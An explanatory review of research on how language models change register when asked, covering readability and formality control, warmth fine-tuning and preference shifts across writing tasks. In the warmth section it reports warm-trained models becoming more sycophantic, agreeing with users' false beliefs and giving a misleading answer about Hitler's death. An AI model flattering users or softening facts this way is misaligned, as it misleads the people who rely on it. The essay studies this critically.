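Suppose a nurse has checked the facts in Ms Okafor's letter and only wants it slightly more formal, because a consultant will sign it. The letter begins:

> We couldn't finish the blood test you had on 3 March, because your sample clotted in the tube.

A model might return either of these (both are invented):

> We could not complete the blood test you had on 3 March because your sample clotted in the tube.

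> Completion of the haematological analysis of 3 March was precluded by coagulation of the specimen.

A formality classifier would probably pass both and might score the second higher. But the second is much too formal. Moving too far or not far enough in the requested direction is miscalibration. The second is also much harder to read, which is a side effect because nobody asked for that. A single formality score can't detect side effects because it measures only formality, and it can't detect miscalibration unless somebody has specified how much formality is enough.

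### Texts as points in a space

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to measure both problems. It describes each text with four numbers, scaled so that 0 and 1 mark the ends of the normal range in a collection of 8,303 texts.

| Attribute | How they measure it | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Flesch-Kincaid grade, the US school year a formula assigns to the text | 2.8 | 12.9 |
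| Formality | Heylighen-Dewaele score, based on parts of speech | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | Average number of words before the type-token ratio falls below a set level | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

The first two measures are simple formulas:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

formality = (% nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles − % pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections + 100) ÷ 2

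A text is then a point in a space with four dimensions. A request to rewrite it has a source (where the text is now), a goal (where the user wants it) and an output (where the model puts it). Three scores describe the result:

steering error = distance between output and goal

miscalibration = part of the error along the requested direction ÷ distance requested

orthogonality = part of the error at right angles to the requested direction ÷ distance moved

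For example, suppose the clinic has a leaflet for ten-year-olds about blood tests and wants a version for fourteen-year-olds that is harder to read but no more formal. If we score only difficulty and formality, in that order, the source is at (0.2, 0.5) and the goal is at (0.6, 0.5), a rise in difficulty from about grade 5 to grade 9. The model's version is at (0.5, 0.8).

The text misses the goal by 0.1 in difficulty and 0.3 in formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.316. The clinic asked for a move of 0.4 in difficulty and the model fell 0.1 short, so miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. The text moved √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.424 in total, and the 0.3 change in formality is at right angles to the request, so orthogonality is 0.3 ÷ 0.424 = 0.71.

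The model added three-quarters of the requested difficulty, but it also made the leaflet more formal by the same amount. Someone who checked only the reading grade would think the leaflet's only fault was being one grade too easy.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested direction and the actual one, so a value of 0.71 corresponds to 45 degrees. It has to be read together with miscalibration, because a model that returns the text unchanged has no side effects but has a miscalibration of 1.

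Orthogonality counts changes to attributes the user didn't mention, but it also rises when the model changes the requested attributes in the wrong proportions. If the clinic asks for 0.4 more difficulty and 0.2 more formality and gets 0.4 more of each, orthogonality is 0.32, even though the model changed only those two attributes.

### How far the models missed

Chang and colleagues set 32 goals for each of 64 texts from news, Reddit, novels and television synopses. Every goal changed three of the four attributes. The prompts used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones, and told the model not to change anything else. The researchers tested GPT models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, the small reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini, and several sizes of Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1.

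Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking a point at random. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. These errors are large, since a text that missed by 0.45 in difficulty alone would be about four and a half school grades off.

Larger models came closer to the requested degree, but their side effects were hardly smaller. In Llama 3.1, median miscalibration was 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality of any model, at 0.718, which is about the same as in the leaflet example. Each request covered three attributes, so some of that figure must come from changing them in the wrong proportions rather than from making unrequested changes. The study doesn't separate the two.

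### Why difficulty and formality move together

Plots of individual requests show that when Llama 3.3 70B was prompted to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, it usually made the text more formal as well.

The likely cause is that difficulty and formality go together in human writing. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of the difficult texts a model was trained on were formal, but only 30 percent of the easy ones. A model that responds to "harder to read" by imitating those difficult texts will usually write formally too. If this explanation is right, requests that go against the pattern should be harder to satisfy, and they were for Llama 3.3 70B. Its median error was 0.404 when the prompt asked it to raise or lower both difficulty and formality, and 0.535 when the prompt asked it to raise one and lower the other. Clinics often need the second kind of request,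 because a letter about a serious diagnosis should be both formal and easy to read.

A model may also link attributes in ways that human text doesn't. When Chang and colleagues analysed rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B, controlling for the source text and the instruction, many pairs of attributes that rose together in the source texts moved in opposite directions in the rewrites. But the source texts came from only four collections, so they may not represent what the model was trained on.

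### Some side effects are what the reader wants

Register features occur together because a situation calls for all of them, so perhaps a text that becomes more formal should also become denser. On this view, a score that penalises the extra density rewards writing that doesn't occur in any real situation.

Some evidence from readers supports this view. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) gave 16 people, mostly researchers, a chatbot with a slider for the complexity of its answers. When they moved the slider down, all 16 wanted less jargon, but 13 also wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter answer. A model that simplified the wording but kept the length constant would not have given most of them what they wanted. Chang and colleagues also give every combination of goals equal weight, including ones they say are rare, such as "more formal but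 shorter", so their averages don't show how often ordinary users get a bad rewrite.

The objection is weaker when the user has ruled the change out, as the prompts in the experiment did. Formality and difficulty can also be separated, at least as these formulas measure them. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to make a Reddit post at grade 6.0 both more formal and easier to read. Where the post said "i know x from high school", the model wrote "The individual in question, who shall be referred to as X", and the grade rose to 13.2. After the training described below, the same model wrote "I am acquainted with x from high school." Formality still rose, from 41.2 to 53.7, but the grade fell slightly to 5.8 because the sentences were shorter.

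A fairer test would compare the models' rewrites with human editors' rewrites, which Chang and colleagues did not have. If editors who are asked for more formality also make a text 0.1 harder to read, only a larger increase should count against a model.

### Prompts, repeated drafts and training

The researchers tried several prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when they added specific suggestions, such as combining short sentences, and removed the instruction not to change anything else. That instruction apparently made the model too cautious. Keeping it reduced side effects with some prompts, but orthogonality, the measure of side effects, stayed high with all of them.

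Another option is best-of-N sampling, which generates several drafts, scores each one and keeps the best. With four drafts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than a single draft from any model in the study, including GPT-4.1. So the small model could produce better rewrites than it usually did. Each further doubling, up to 128 drafts, lowered the error by at most 0.031.

A simple formula shows when this is worth trying. If each draft has a probability p of being good enough, and the drafts are independent, then:

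P(at least one good draft) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If one draft in 20 is good enough, 36 drafts have an 84 percent chance of including at least one good one. If only one in 1,000 is good enough, the chance falls below 4 percent, and the clinic needs a better prompt or a different model.

Chang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, penalizing steering error. For simplicity, they used only difficulty and formality, and each training request changed one of them. The averages in the table are for new texts and aren't comparable with the medians above, because the task was easier.

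| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 drafts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error clearly reduced miscalibration, and a single draft from the trained model beat the best of 128 from the original. Side effects, measured as orthogonality, did not improve. The original model's orthogonality was low partly because it copied 13 percent of the texts word for word, which produces no side effects, and the trained model never did this.

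Rewarding only one kind of accuracy made the other kind worse. The model trained only to avoid side effects had a miscalibration of 1.463, which is worse on average than returning every text unchanged.

The study also reports that training almost removed the gap in side effects between requests for changes in the same direction and in opposite directions. The gap closed mainly because results got worse on the easier, same-direction requests. Their orthogonality score rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while the score for opposite directions improved only from 0.330 to 0.317.

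### Asking for a school grade

Researchers have tested reading level more than any other attribute, partly because health organisations set targets for it. In *Unlocking the Ability of Generative Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Communication*, Amin, Skaggs and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT to explain 200 childhood conditions and symptoms, using 36 prompts that combined three wordings with twelve school grades. They measured the reading level of each answer by averaging four readability formulas.

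The wording made a large difference, but no wording gave accurate results:

| Prompt | Grade 1 requested | Grade 12 requested |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a first grader…" | 10.5 | 12.8 |
| "I am a physician…" | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| "You are a health literacy tool…" | 6.6 | 11.1 |

When the user claimed to be a pupil, requests eleven grades apart produced answers 2.3 grades apart. For grades 1 to 5, the other two prompts also asked for basic words and short sentences, which probably helped.

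Amin and colleagues then chose, for each condition, the answer closest to each of four target levels. This is best-of-N sampling with a different prompt for each draft. The medians matched the targets of 7.5, 9.5 and 11.5, and the median for the 5.5 target was 5.8.

However, the selected answers also differed in length. The median was 357 words at the hardest level and only 97 at the easiest, so the youngest readers got much less explanation. The selection rule can't explain this, because it chose the longest answer when several fitted. The cause may be the request for short sentences. The "health literacy tool" prompt included that request for grade 5 but not for grade 6, and the median answer was 114 words for grade 5 and 306 for grade 6, although their measured grades differed by only 0.8. ChatGPT may have applied "keeping sentences short" to the whole answer. A clinic could avoid this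 by setting a minimum length as well as a grade.

The study doesn't specify the version of ChatGPT, which may be old. Other evidence on older models supports its findings. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review, found that GPT-4 reached a fifth-grade target in two of seven attempts and a sixth-grade target in eight of twelve.

Some studies report better results because their tests are easier to pass. In *Bridging the Health Literacy Gap for Patients With Oral Cancer*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all made leaflets easier to read, and Claude passed the target of 80 on a reading-ease scale. But a minimum score can't detect text that is too simple, so a leaflet written for a six-year-old would also pass.

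Newer models also miss the requested level. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, asked gpt-5-mini, grok-4.1-fast and gemini-3-flash for passages at five levels, from grades 6–8 to grades 14–20. Only 21 to 32 percent of the passages fell in the right range. At the two easiest levels they were about two to three grades below the middle of the range. At the hardest level they were at least eight grades above the middle, beyond grade 25. These models made the levels too different, whereas the older ChatGPT had made them too similar. The two studies used differently worded requests, so the change may not be due to the models alone.

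Because the errors were so regular, Zhou and colleagues could correct them automatically. In their system, a program calculates the grade of an existing passage. If the grade is outside the target range, the model replaces words, restructures sentences or both. The program rejects the edit if it loses too many names, numbers and keywords or doesn't bring the grade closer to the target. The system makes up to five rounds of edits.

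With this loop, gpt-5-mini reached the target range 92.5 percent of the time and grok-4.1-fast 98.8 percent, in fewer than two rounds on average. The comparison with single prompts isn't quite fair, because the loop started from finished passages instead of writing from scratch. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the target is weak evidence that people would find the passages easier, because the loop keeps editing until the formula gives the right number.

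### Small steps are harder than large ones

A user may want several versions that differ by even steps, as with Panigrahi and August's slider. They asked recent models to answer each of 98 scientific questions in five versions, for readers from a college student to a senior researcher. They measured jargon as the share of words not on a list of 3,000 familiar ones, and had GPT-4.1 count the separate facts. The table shows how often all five versions were in the right order.

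| Model | Jargon | Facts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 46% | 33% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% |

The models reliably made the versions for more expert readers longer, but often failed to make them more technical or more informative. At the first step, from college student to junior PhD student, every model increased jargon in at least 88 percent of cases. At the last step, from postdoctoral to senior researcher, GPT-5.1 did so in only 28 percent. Those two readers may not need different amounts of jargon, but even when the audiences ranged from a child to an expert, GPT-5.1 put all five versions in order of jargon only 18 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Claude with thinking. A random order of five versions would be correct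 only once in 120 tries, so the models did better than these percentages suggest.

Tests of graded formality have used smaller models. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories with a formality between 0 and 1, such as 0.3, and measured the results with a trained scorer. The largest model, Qwen3 14B, missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random numbers. Models of 3 to 4 billion parameters tended to write too formally, and when told how far off they were, they often overshot in the other direction.

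The task is partly unfair, because a model can't infer from the number alone which texts a particular scorer would rate 0.3. Examples helped two of the three smaller models. With five examples in the prompt and up to five turns of conversation, Qwen3 4B had a median error of only 0.09. A nurse who wants a letter "slightly more formal" could similarly show the model one letter that is formal enough and one that is too formal.

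Setting two qualities at once is harder still. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked three models for texts at five levels of formality, politeness, clarity and other qualities, and had GPT-4.1 rank them. A score of 1 means the ranking matched the request perfectly. When arguments had to vary only in formality, Qwen3 14B scored 0.99 and Llama 3.2 11B scored 0.92. When the prompt also set a random level of assertiveness, Qwen still scored 0.94 but Llama fell to 0.41. Control of clarity suffered more. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.92 for clarity in stories, but 0.29 when the prompt also set politeness.

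Five letters can be in the right order of formality even if each is more formal than requested, so we can't detect miscalibration from rankings alone. None of these experiments tested graded formality in a leading assistant, which would probably do better.

### How much the formulas can show

Most of these results depend on readability formulas, which are crude. The nurse's sentence at the start of this section has 18 words and 23 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 6.5. Removing "because" and splitting the sentence gives "We couldn't finish the blood test you had on 3 March. Your sample clotted in the tube." The grade falls to 2.3, but Ms Okafor now has to infer that the clotting is why the test wasn't finished.

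The formulas can also detect side effects that readers might not notice. Chang and colleagues' trained model made a news story informal by writing that a singer "is just totally getting roasted on Twitter right now". The grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6 because the informal version averaged 33 words per sentence instead of 23. That rates it as harder to read, though many people would disagree. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B compare originals with rewrites, its judgments matched the formulas' 73 percent of the time, both on which text was harder and on which was more formal. Llama 3.1 8B is a weak judge, so this neither confirms nor discredits the formulas.

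The exact scores are therefore less reliable than the overall finding that models change things nobody asked them to change. That finding doesn't depend on Flesch-Kincaid, since the drop from 357 words to 97 in Amin and colleagues' study is a plain word count, and Panigrahi and August found inconsistent changes by measuring jargon and facts.

Chang and colleagues' method also works with other measures. *Can LLMs Control Readability?* (2026), which generates Arabic texts for language learners, combines predicted readability with vocabulary lists and sentence structure. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) chooses words by predicting how readers' eyes will move over them. The clinic could start with a simpler check, recording the number of words and contractions in each rewrite alongside its grade. If the grade is right but the contractions have disappeared, the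 model has probably made the letter more formal as well.

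## Whether register can change while the substance stays the same

A rewrite that comes out too long is a nuisance, but one that gives different advice could do harm. Suppose the clinic puts a chatbot on its website and switches it to a friendlier tone. Whoever approves the switch is probably relying on an argument like this:

1. The same content can appear in different registers.
2. A language model represents register separately enough from content to change one without the other.
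3. So changing the register leaves accuracy, judgement and advice as they were.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because a model that can change only its register may still change other things when trained or prompted in a particular way. Both premises are also only partly true.

### When tone is also a claim

"We couldn't finish the test" and "We were unable to complete the test" differ in register but report the same fact. Reassurance is harder to reword. The clinic knows that a clotted sample isn't a sign of illness, but nobody has analysed Ms Okafor's blood, so it doesn't know whether she is well. These sentences are invented:

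| Wording | What she may conclude |
|---|---|
| "The clotting doesn't mean anything is wrong with you." | The clotting is no evidence of illness |
| "It's probably nothing to worry about." | There is some chance of a problem |
| "You're absolutely fine!" | She is well |
| "You might like to book another test when you have a moment." | The test is optional |

Only the first sentence matches what the clinic knows. "Probably" sounds gentle, but it also states a probability that the clinic has no basis for. "You're absolutely fine!" is warmer still, and turns a statement about the tube into a diagnosis. The last sentence is so politely indirect that it turns a request into a suggestion. Even if every sentence in a short, friendly letter is true, Ms Okafor may take it as the all-clear if it leaves out "we don't have a result yet".

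Readers can't always tell whether a hedge expresses tact or doubt. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert argued in 2006 that this explains why people judge a "possible" illness to be more probable when it is more severe. Listeners are more likely to hear "possible" as politeness when the illness is severe, so they assume the speaker is surer than the word suggests. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, doctors may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognise the understatement, but those who take it literally underestimate how likely the doctor thinks malignancy is. A model that softens "probably" to "possibly" creates the same risk.

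Hedges are also part of how doctors normally talk. In ten recorded consultations, *Modes of Interaction in Naturally Occurring Medical Encounters With General Practitioners* found hardly any explicit certainty and many remarks like "I don't think there's anything worrying going on". A model that imitates this register could express doubt even where the facts are certain.

Tact doesn't have to change the claim. *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news* reports an experiment in which people played a specialist and wrote a letter about a diagnosis, either to the patient or to the patient's family doctor. The letters to patients were longer and contained more words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", but they didn't contain more explicit hedges such as "possibly". The writers expressed most of their tact without changing how certain the diagnosis sounded.

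A more basic objection comes from Halliday's tradition in linguistics. Dialects are typically different ways of saying the same thing, but Matthiessen's *Registerial cartography* describes register variation as variation in meaning that goes with the context, with "no higher-level constant" behind it. On this view, the laboratory's note and Ms Okafor's letter aren't two versions of one message. That is a fair description of whole registers, and the two texts do differ greatly in content, but they can still share particular facts. The clinic can list the claims the letter must keep, each with its degree of certainty: the sample clotted, there is no result yet, the clotting isn't a sign of illness, and she needs another test. The first premise is plausible for a list like that, and a nurse can check it.

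### Partial separation inside the model

Kialy and colleagues found a partly shared direction for informality in Gemma-2-9B-IT, but they don't claim that it is free of content. They call a strict separation of meaning from social use "conceptually ill-posed", because speakers create a register partly by choosing which meanings and feelings to express. For example, "That movie was straight fire" is both more casual and more enthusiastic than "That film was good".

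*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes an attempt to separate style from content. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote pairs of news headlines with the same content but different styles, and other pairs with the same style but different content. The researchers trained a system on these pairs to split each headline's internal representation into a content part and a style part. The parts could be recombined accurately, but the split was poor, and the style part mostly recorded grammatical structure. This was partly because the instruction to keep the style constant had mainly kept the sentence structure constant in the training pairs. A better method might separate style and content more fully.

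More encouragingly, two studies suggest that a fact can stay the same while its expression changes, though neither varied register. To name Kenya's continent, a model has to retrieve the link with Africa and then express it. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) found that a change to this retrieved content inside the model carried over from answers given as continent names ("Africa") to answers given as adjectives ("African"). The transfer reached its limit when the answer was an arbitrary code. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested eight models on facts about Nigeria, with questions in four Nigerian languages. Asking for the answers in English instead changed average accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.9 points.

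The representation of content can also depend on the conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) identified a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers. After the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples, the two kinds of answer swapped places along that direction. A direction measured in one context may therefore not mean the same thing in another, although asking for a friendly letter is a much milder instruction than declaring "opposite day".

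The usual reply is that partial separation is enough for many purposes. If the clinic only wants a slightly plainer letter, it hardly matters that the model's representation of plainness includes a little cheerfulness. How much overlap is tolerable depends on the size of the change. Suppose one direction in the model's activations tracks informality, another tracks how serious the news sounds, both have length 1, and θ is the angle between them. Then:

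shift in seriousness = strength of the push towards informality × cos θ

If cos θ is −0.1, a push of strength 1 lowers seriousness by 0.1, which readers may not notice. A push of strength 10 lowers it by 1, as much as deliberately making the news sound less serious would. These numbers are invented, and real models are less orderly, but the example shows why a small change of register can be safe when a large one isn't.

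Even if a model held register and facts in completely separate places, training could still alter both.

### Five models trained to be warmer

In the largest direct test of the conclusion, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*, April 2026).

The researchers began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 answers to be warmer, and told it to keep the exact meaning and factual accuracy. The warmer style included empathy, words like "we", informal wording and validation of the user. They then trained each model on the rewritten answers and compared it with its original version.

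Both versions answered 500 questions from each of three datasets, TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as a user might ask them), plus 125 questions that tested resistance to disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human ones.

The original models got between 4 and 35 percent of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. After controlling for model and task, the average increase was 7.43 points. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points can't be the average for plain questions, because the increase was below 10 points on every task.

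The researchers also added to each question a sentence about the user's feelings, their relationship with the model, or what was at stake. In a separate condition, they added a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
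| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The rise for emotions came mainly from sadness, since anger and happiness made no significant difference. This is especially worrying for a clinic, because the patients who most need a correct answer are often frightened and unhappy.

In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, someone asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model answered that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and presented the escape as an idea supported by documents.

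### Ruling out other explanations

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had damaged the models in ways unrelated to tone. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. OpenAI says that a tone setting doesn't affect what ChatGPT can do, and that could be true even if the model gives more wrong answers in conversation.

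Answer length explains little of the increase in errors after warmth training. Warm answers averaged 734 characters and original ones 877, and shorter answers tended to contain more errors. But errors rose by only 0.32 points for each 100 characters fewer, so the 143-character difference accounts for less than half a point. With length held constant, warmth training still raised errors by 6.99 points.

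In the most informative check, the researchers took the same conversations, had the answers rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style, and trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on them. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79 percent of the conditions.

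Finally, the researchers put the warmth instructions in the system prompts of those three models, without training them. Accuracy fell again, but by less and not in every test. The largest losses, 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama, came when the user had stated a wrong belief. A clinic that only changes its chatbot's prompt takes a smaller risk than one that retrains the chatbot, but it should still test the result.

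The training data make the result more puzzling. GPT-4o had rewritten the answers to be warmer without changing their content, as far as the researchers could tell from 50 samples, so an answer can clearly be both warm and correct. Yet models trained on these answers became less accurate. The check of 50 samples may have missed some softened facts. Otherwise, the models must have linked warmth with agreement on their own, probably because the two so often go together in human writing.

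### Why warmth is a special case

Warmth is more likely than formality to change the content of an answer. Replacing "couldn't" with "could not" gives a writer no reason to agree with the reader. Warmth concerns the relationship between writer and reader, and people often protect a relationship by avoiding contradiction, softening bad news or telling a white lie. If Ms Okafor writes that she is sure the clotting means leukaemia, a helpful answer has to contradict her, which is harder to do warmly.

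The cold result shows that changing a model's tone doesn't necessarily make it less accurate. But coldness and formality are different, so the result doesn't show that formality is harmless. A letter of condolence is formal and warm, while "No. Wrong." is cold and informal. The warm style also included informal wording, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that wording from the effect of the rest of the style. Doing so would require training models for formality alone and testing them in the same way.

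The cold control has weaknesses too. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. They also had to train the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate because its training was less stable, though the open models used identical settings. If the original models already wrote fairly neutrally, the cold training may have changed them less.

The researchers note several limits on how far their results apply. Their questions had clear right answers, while people often ask chatbots for personal advice. Messages that combine a factual question, strong emotion and a wrong belief may be rare in practice. Companies may use more sophisticated training than a single round of fine-tuning, and all five models date from 2024. The danger is smaller for a letter to Ms Okafor than for a chatbot answering from memory, because the clinic supplies the facts and a nurse can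 check them.

### A dispute about the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (October 2026) argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that Ibrahim and colleagues had misidentified the cause of these declines. Shi's team built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and used it to train three models of about 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They trained one version of each model on warm rewrites and another on the original answers.

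Averaged over the three models, training on the unaltered answers lowered accuracy by 7 points on TruthfulQA, 7 on TriviaQA and 5 on MedQA, while training on the warm answers lowered it by 6, 7 and 5. Accuracy fell, as Ibrahim and colleagues had found, but here the tone contributed almost nothing to the loss. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the mismatch between long, rambling chats in the training data and short factual questions in the tests.

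That explanation doesn't account for the cold models, which learned from the same conversations as the warm ones and stayed accurate. Both studies' findings could hold for the models they tested. Shi and colleagues used small models and almost ten times as many conversations, which could cause more general forgetting, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train a cold version of their smallest models. The new study also provides little evidence about agreement with false beliefs. The original models resisted the user's view less than 7 percent of the time on that test, so their resistance couldn't fall much further.

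As a remedy, Shi and colleagues then trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks, with the tone matched to each task: direct for mathematics, firm for users with mistaken views, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. For comparison, they trained other models to be warm in every case. This time, factual accuracy barely changed with either approach. The table shows results on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true.

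| | Original | Warm throughout | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, which fits poorly with the paper's title. But with the larger set of conversations, the warm models were more honest than those trained on unaltered answers, so the effect isn't consistent. Matching the tone to the task seems like a sensible default, although it lowered Llama's score on a coding test from 43 to 32 percent.

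Prompting for warmth also gave mixed results. Asking GPT-4o-mini to be warm throughout cut its TriviaQA score from 73 to 62 percent, while asking it to be warm only in response to emotional content produced its best score. Asking Llama to be warm throughout improved its mathematics score but halved its medical reasoning score.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together during training, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, like those a skilled therapist might give. Neither they nor Shi and colleagues tested these remedies fully, but Shi and colleagues did train one model with a reward centred on empathy. It became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts.

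### Preferences that change with the task

Accuracy is the easiest part of substance to test, because testers can look up the answer, while judgements are harder to test. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether models keep the same preferences when they write different kinds of text. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. The models wrote out their reasoning before they chose.

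The register of that reasoning changed as expected. Vlog scripts and Reddit posts had five to ten times as many contractions as text written with no task. School essays had the most passives and nominalisations. With no task, the models wrote much as they did for news and school essays, but with more hedges than in any other condition, so text written with no task is not a neutral baseline.

The models' choices also changed with the task. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. When each model's rankings on a trait were compared between every pair of tasks, 37 percent of the comparisons showed a significant difference. In Llama 3.3 70B, rewording the prompt produced differences in 10 percent of comparisons and changing the temperature in 5 percent, about as many as chance alone would produce. All five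 models moved towards countries in the Global South when writing a vlog, and towards the Global North when they had no task.

The other experiment asked for choices between 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, sums of money, animals saved and AI systems gaining power. From the choices, the researchers calculated a value for each outcome, with "no change" set at 0, and an exchange rate between any two:

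exchange rate = value of A ÷ value of B (ignoring minus signs)

The overall order was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. Saving a life nearly always ranked above receiving money, and nuclear war was always near the bottom. But 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five conditions was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio exaggerates small changes when the outcome in the denominator has a value close to 0, so the ratio of 1.89 for exchanging money against a human life is a better guide. In a school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a vlog and for none in the other conditions.

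These changes can't be attributed to register alone. A Reddit post differs from a school essay in audience, purpose and point of view as well as formality, and the models may have predicted what a typical Reddit user would prefer. Trhlik and colleagues don't separate that explanation from a change in the models' own preferences. When nine models wrote 22,500 ordinary texts that didn't require a choice, scores for emotion and personality typically differed from those of a reference text by only 0.3 percentage points. The large shifts appeared when the models had to pick a side.

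The distinction is of little help, though, to someone who sets a register by describing the situation, because a description that makes the model write like a vlogger may also lead it to make a vlogger's choices. Even a change of format can affect what a model chooses. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compared answers in ordinary chat with answers in JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. When asked to name a favourite of some kind, 31 of the 44 models gave more generic answers in JSON, and one model's choice of "butterfly" rose from 15 to 100 percent.

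### The wording of the question

The register of the user's message can also affect the answer. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) reworded test questions as people might say them aloud. Casual spoken wording significantly lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 combinations of model and test, but a prepared, formal spoken style didn't have the same effect. Adding only fillers such as "um" to the written questions reproduced the drop in Llama, though it barely affected Phi-4. The models tended to misread the question and solve a different problem.

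The politeness of a prompt has less effect on the answers. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that on philosophy questions, GPT and Llama scored about 3 points higher with neutral prompts than with very rude ones. GPT scored about 2 points lower with very polite prompts than with neutral ones, and Gemini showed no clear effect. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did 3 percent better with neutral prompts than with rude ones, and that it checked the answer options more carefully with the neutral prompts.

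Dialect can make a bigger difference. Koul (2026), in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, put 279 factual questions to a Claude Opus model in three varieties of English. The model answered 60.2 percent correctly in standard English, 52.3 percent in African American English and 48.4 percent in Indian English. A program produced the dialect versions by rule, so they may be less natural than real speech. Claude Opus also judged which versions kept the original meaning, which probably removed some of the questions it found hardest to understand. Koul calls these varieties registers, but they are dialects, and their speakers can't be expected to switch when they use a chatbot, so the clinic should test its chatbot with messages written the way its patients write.

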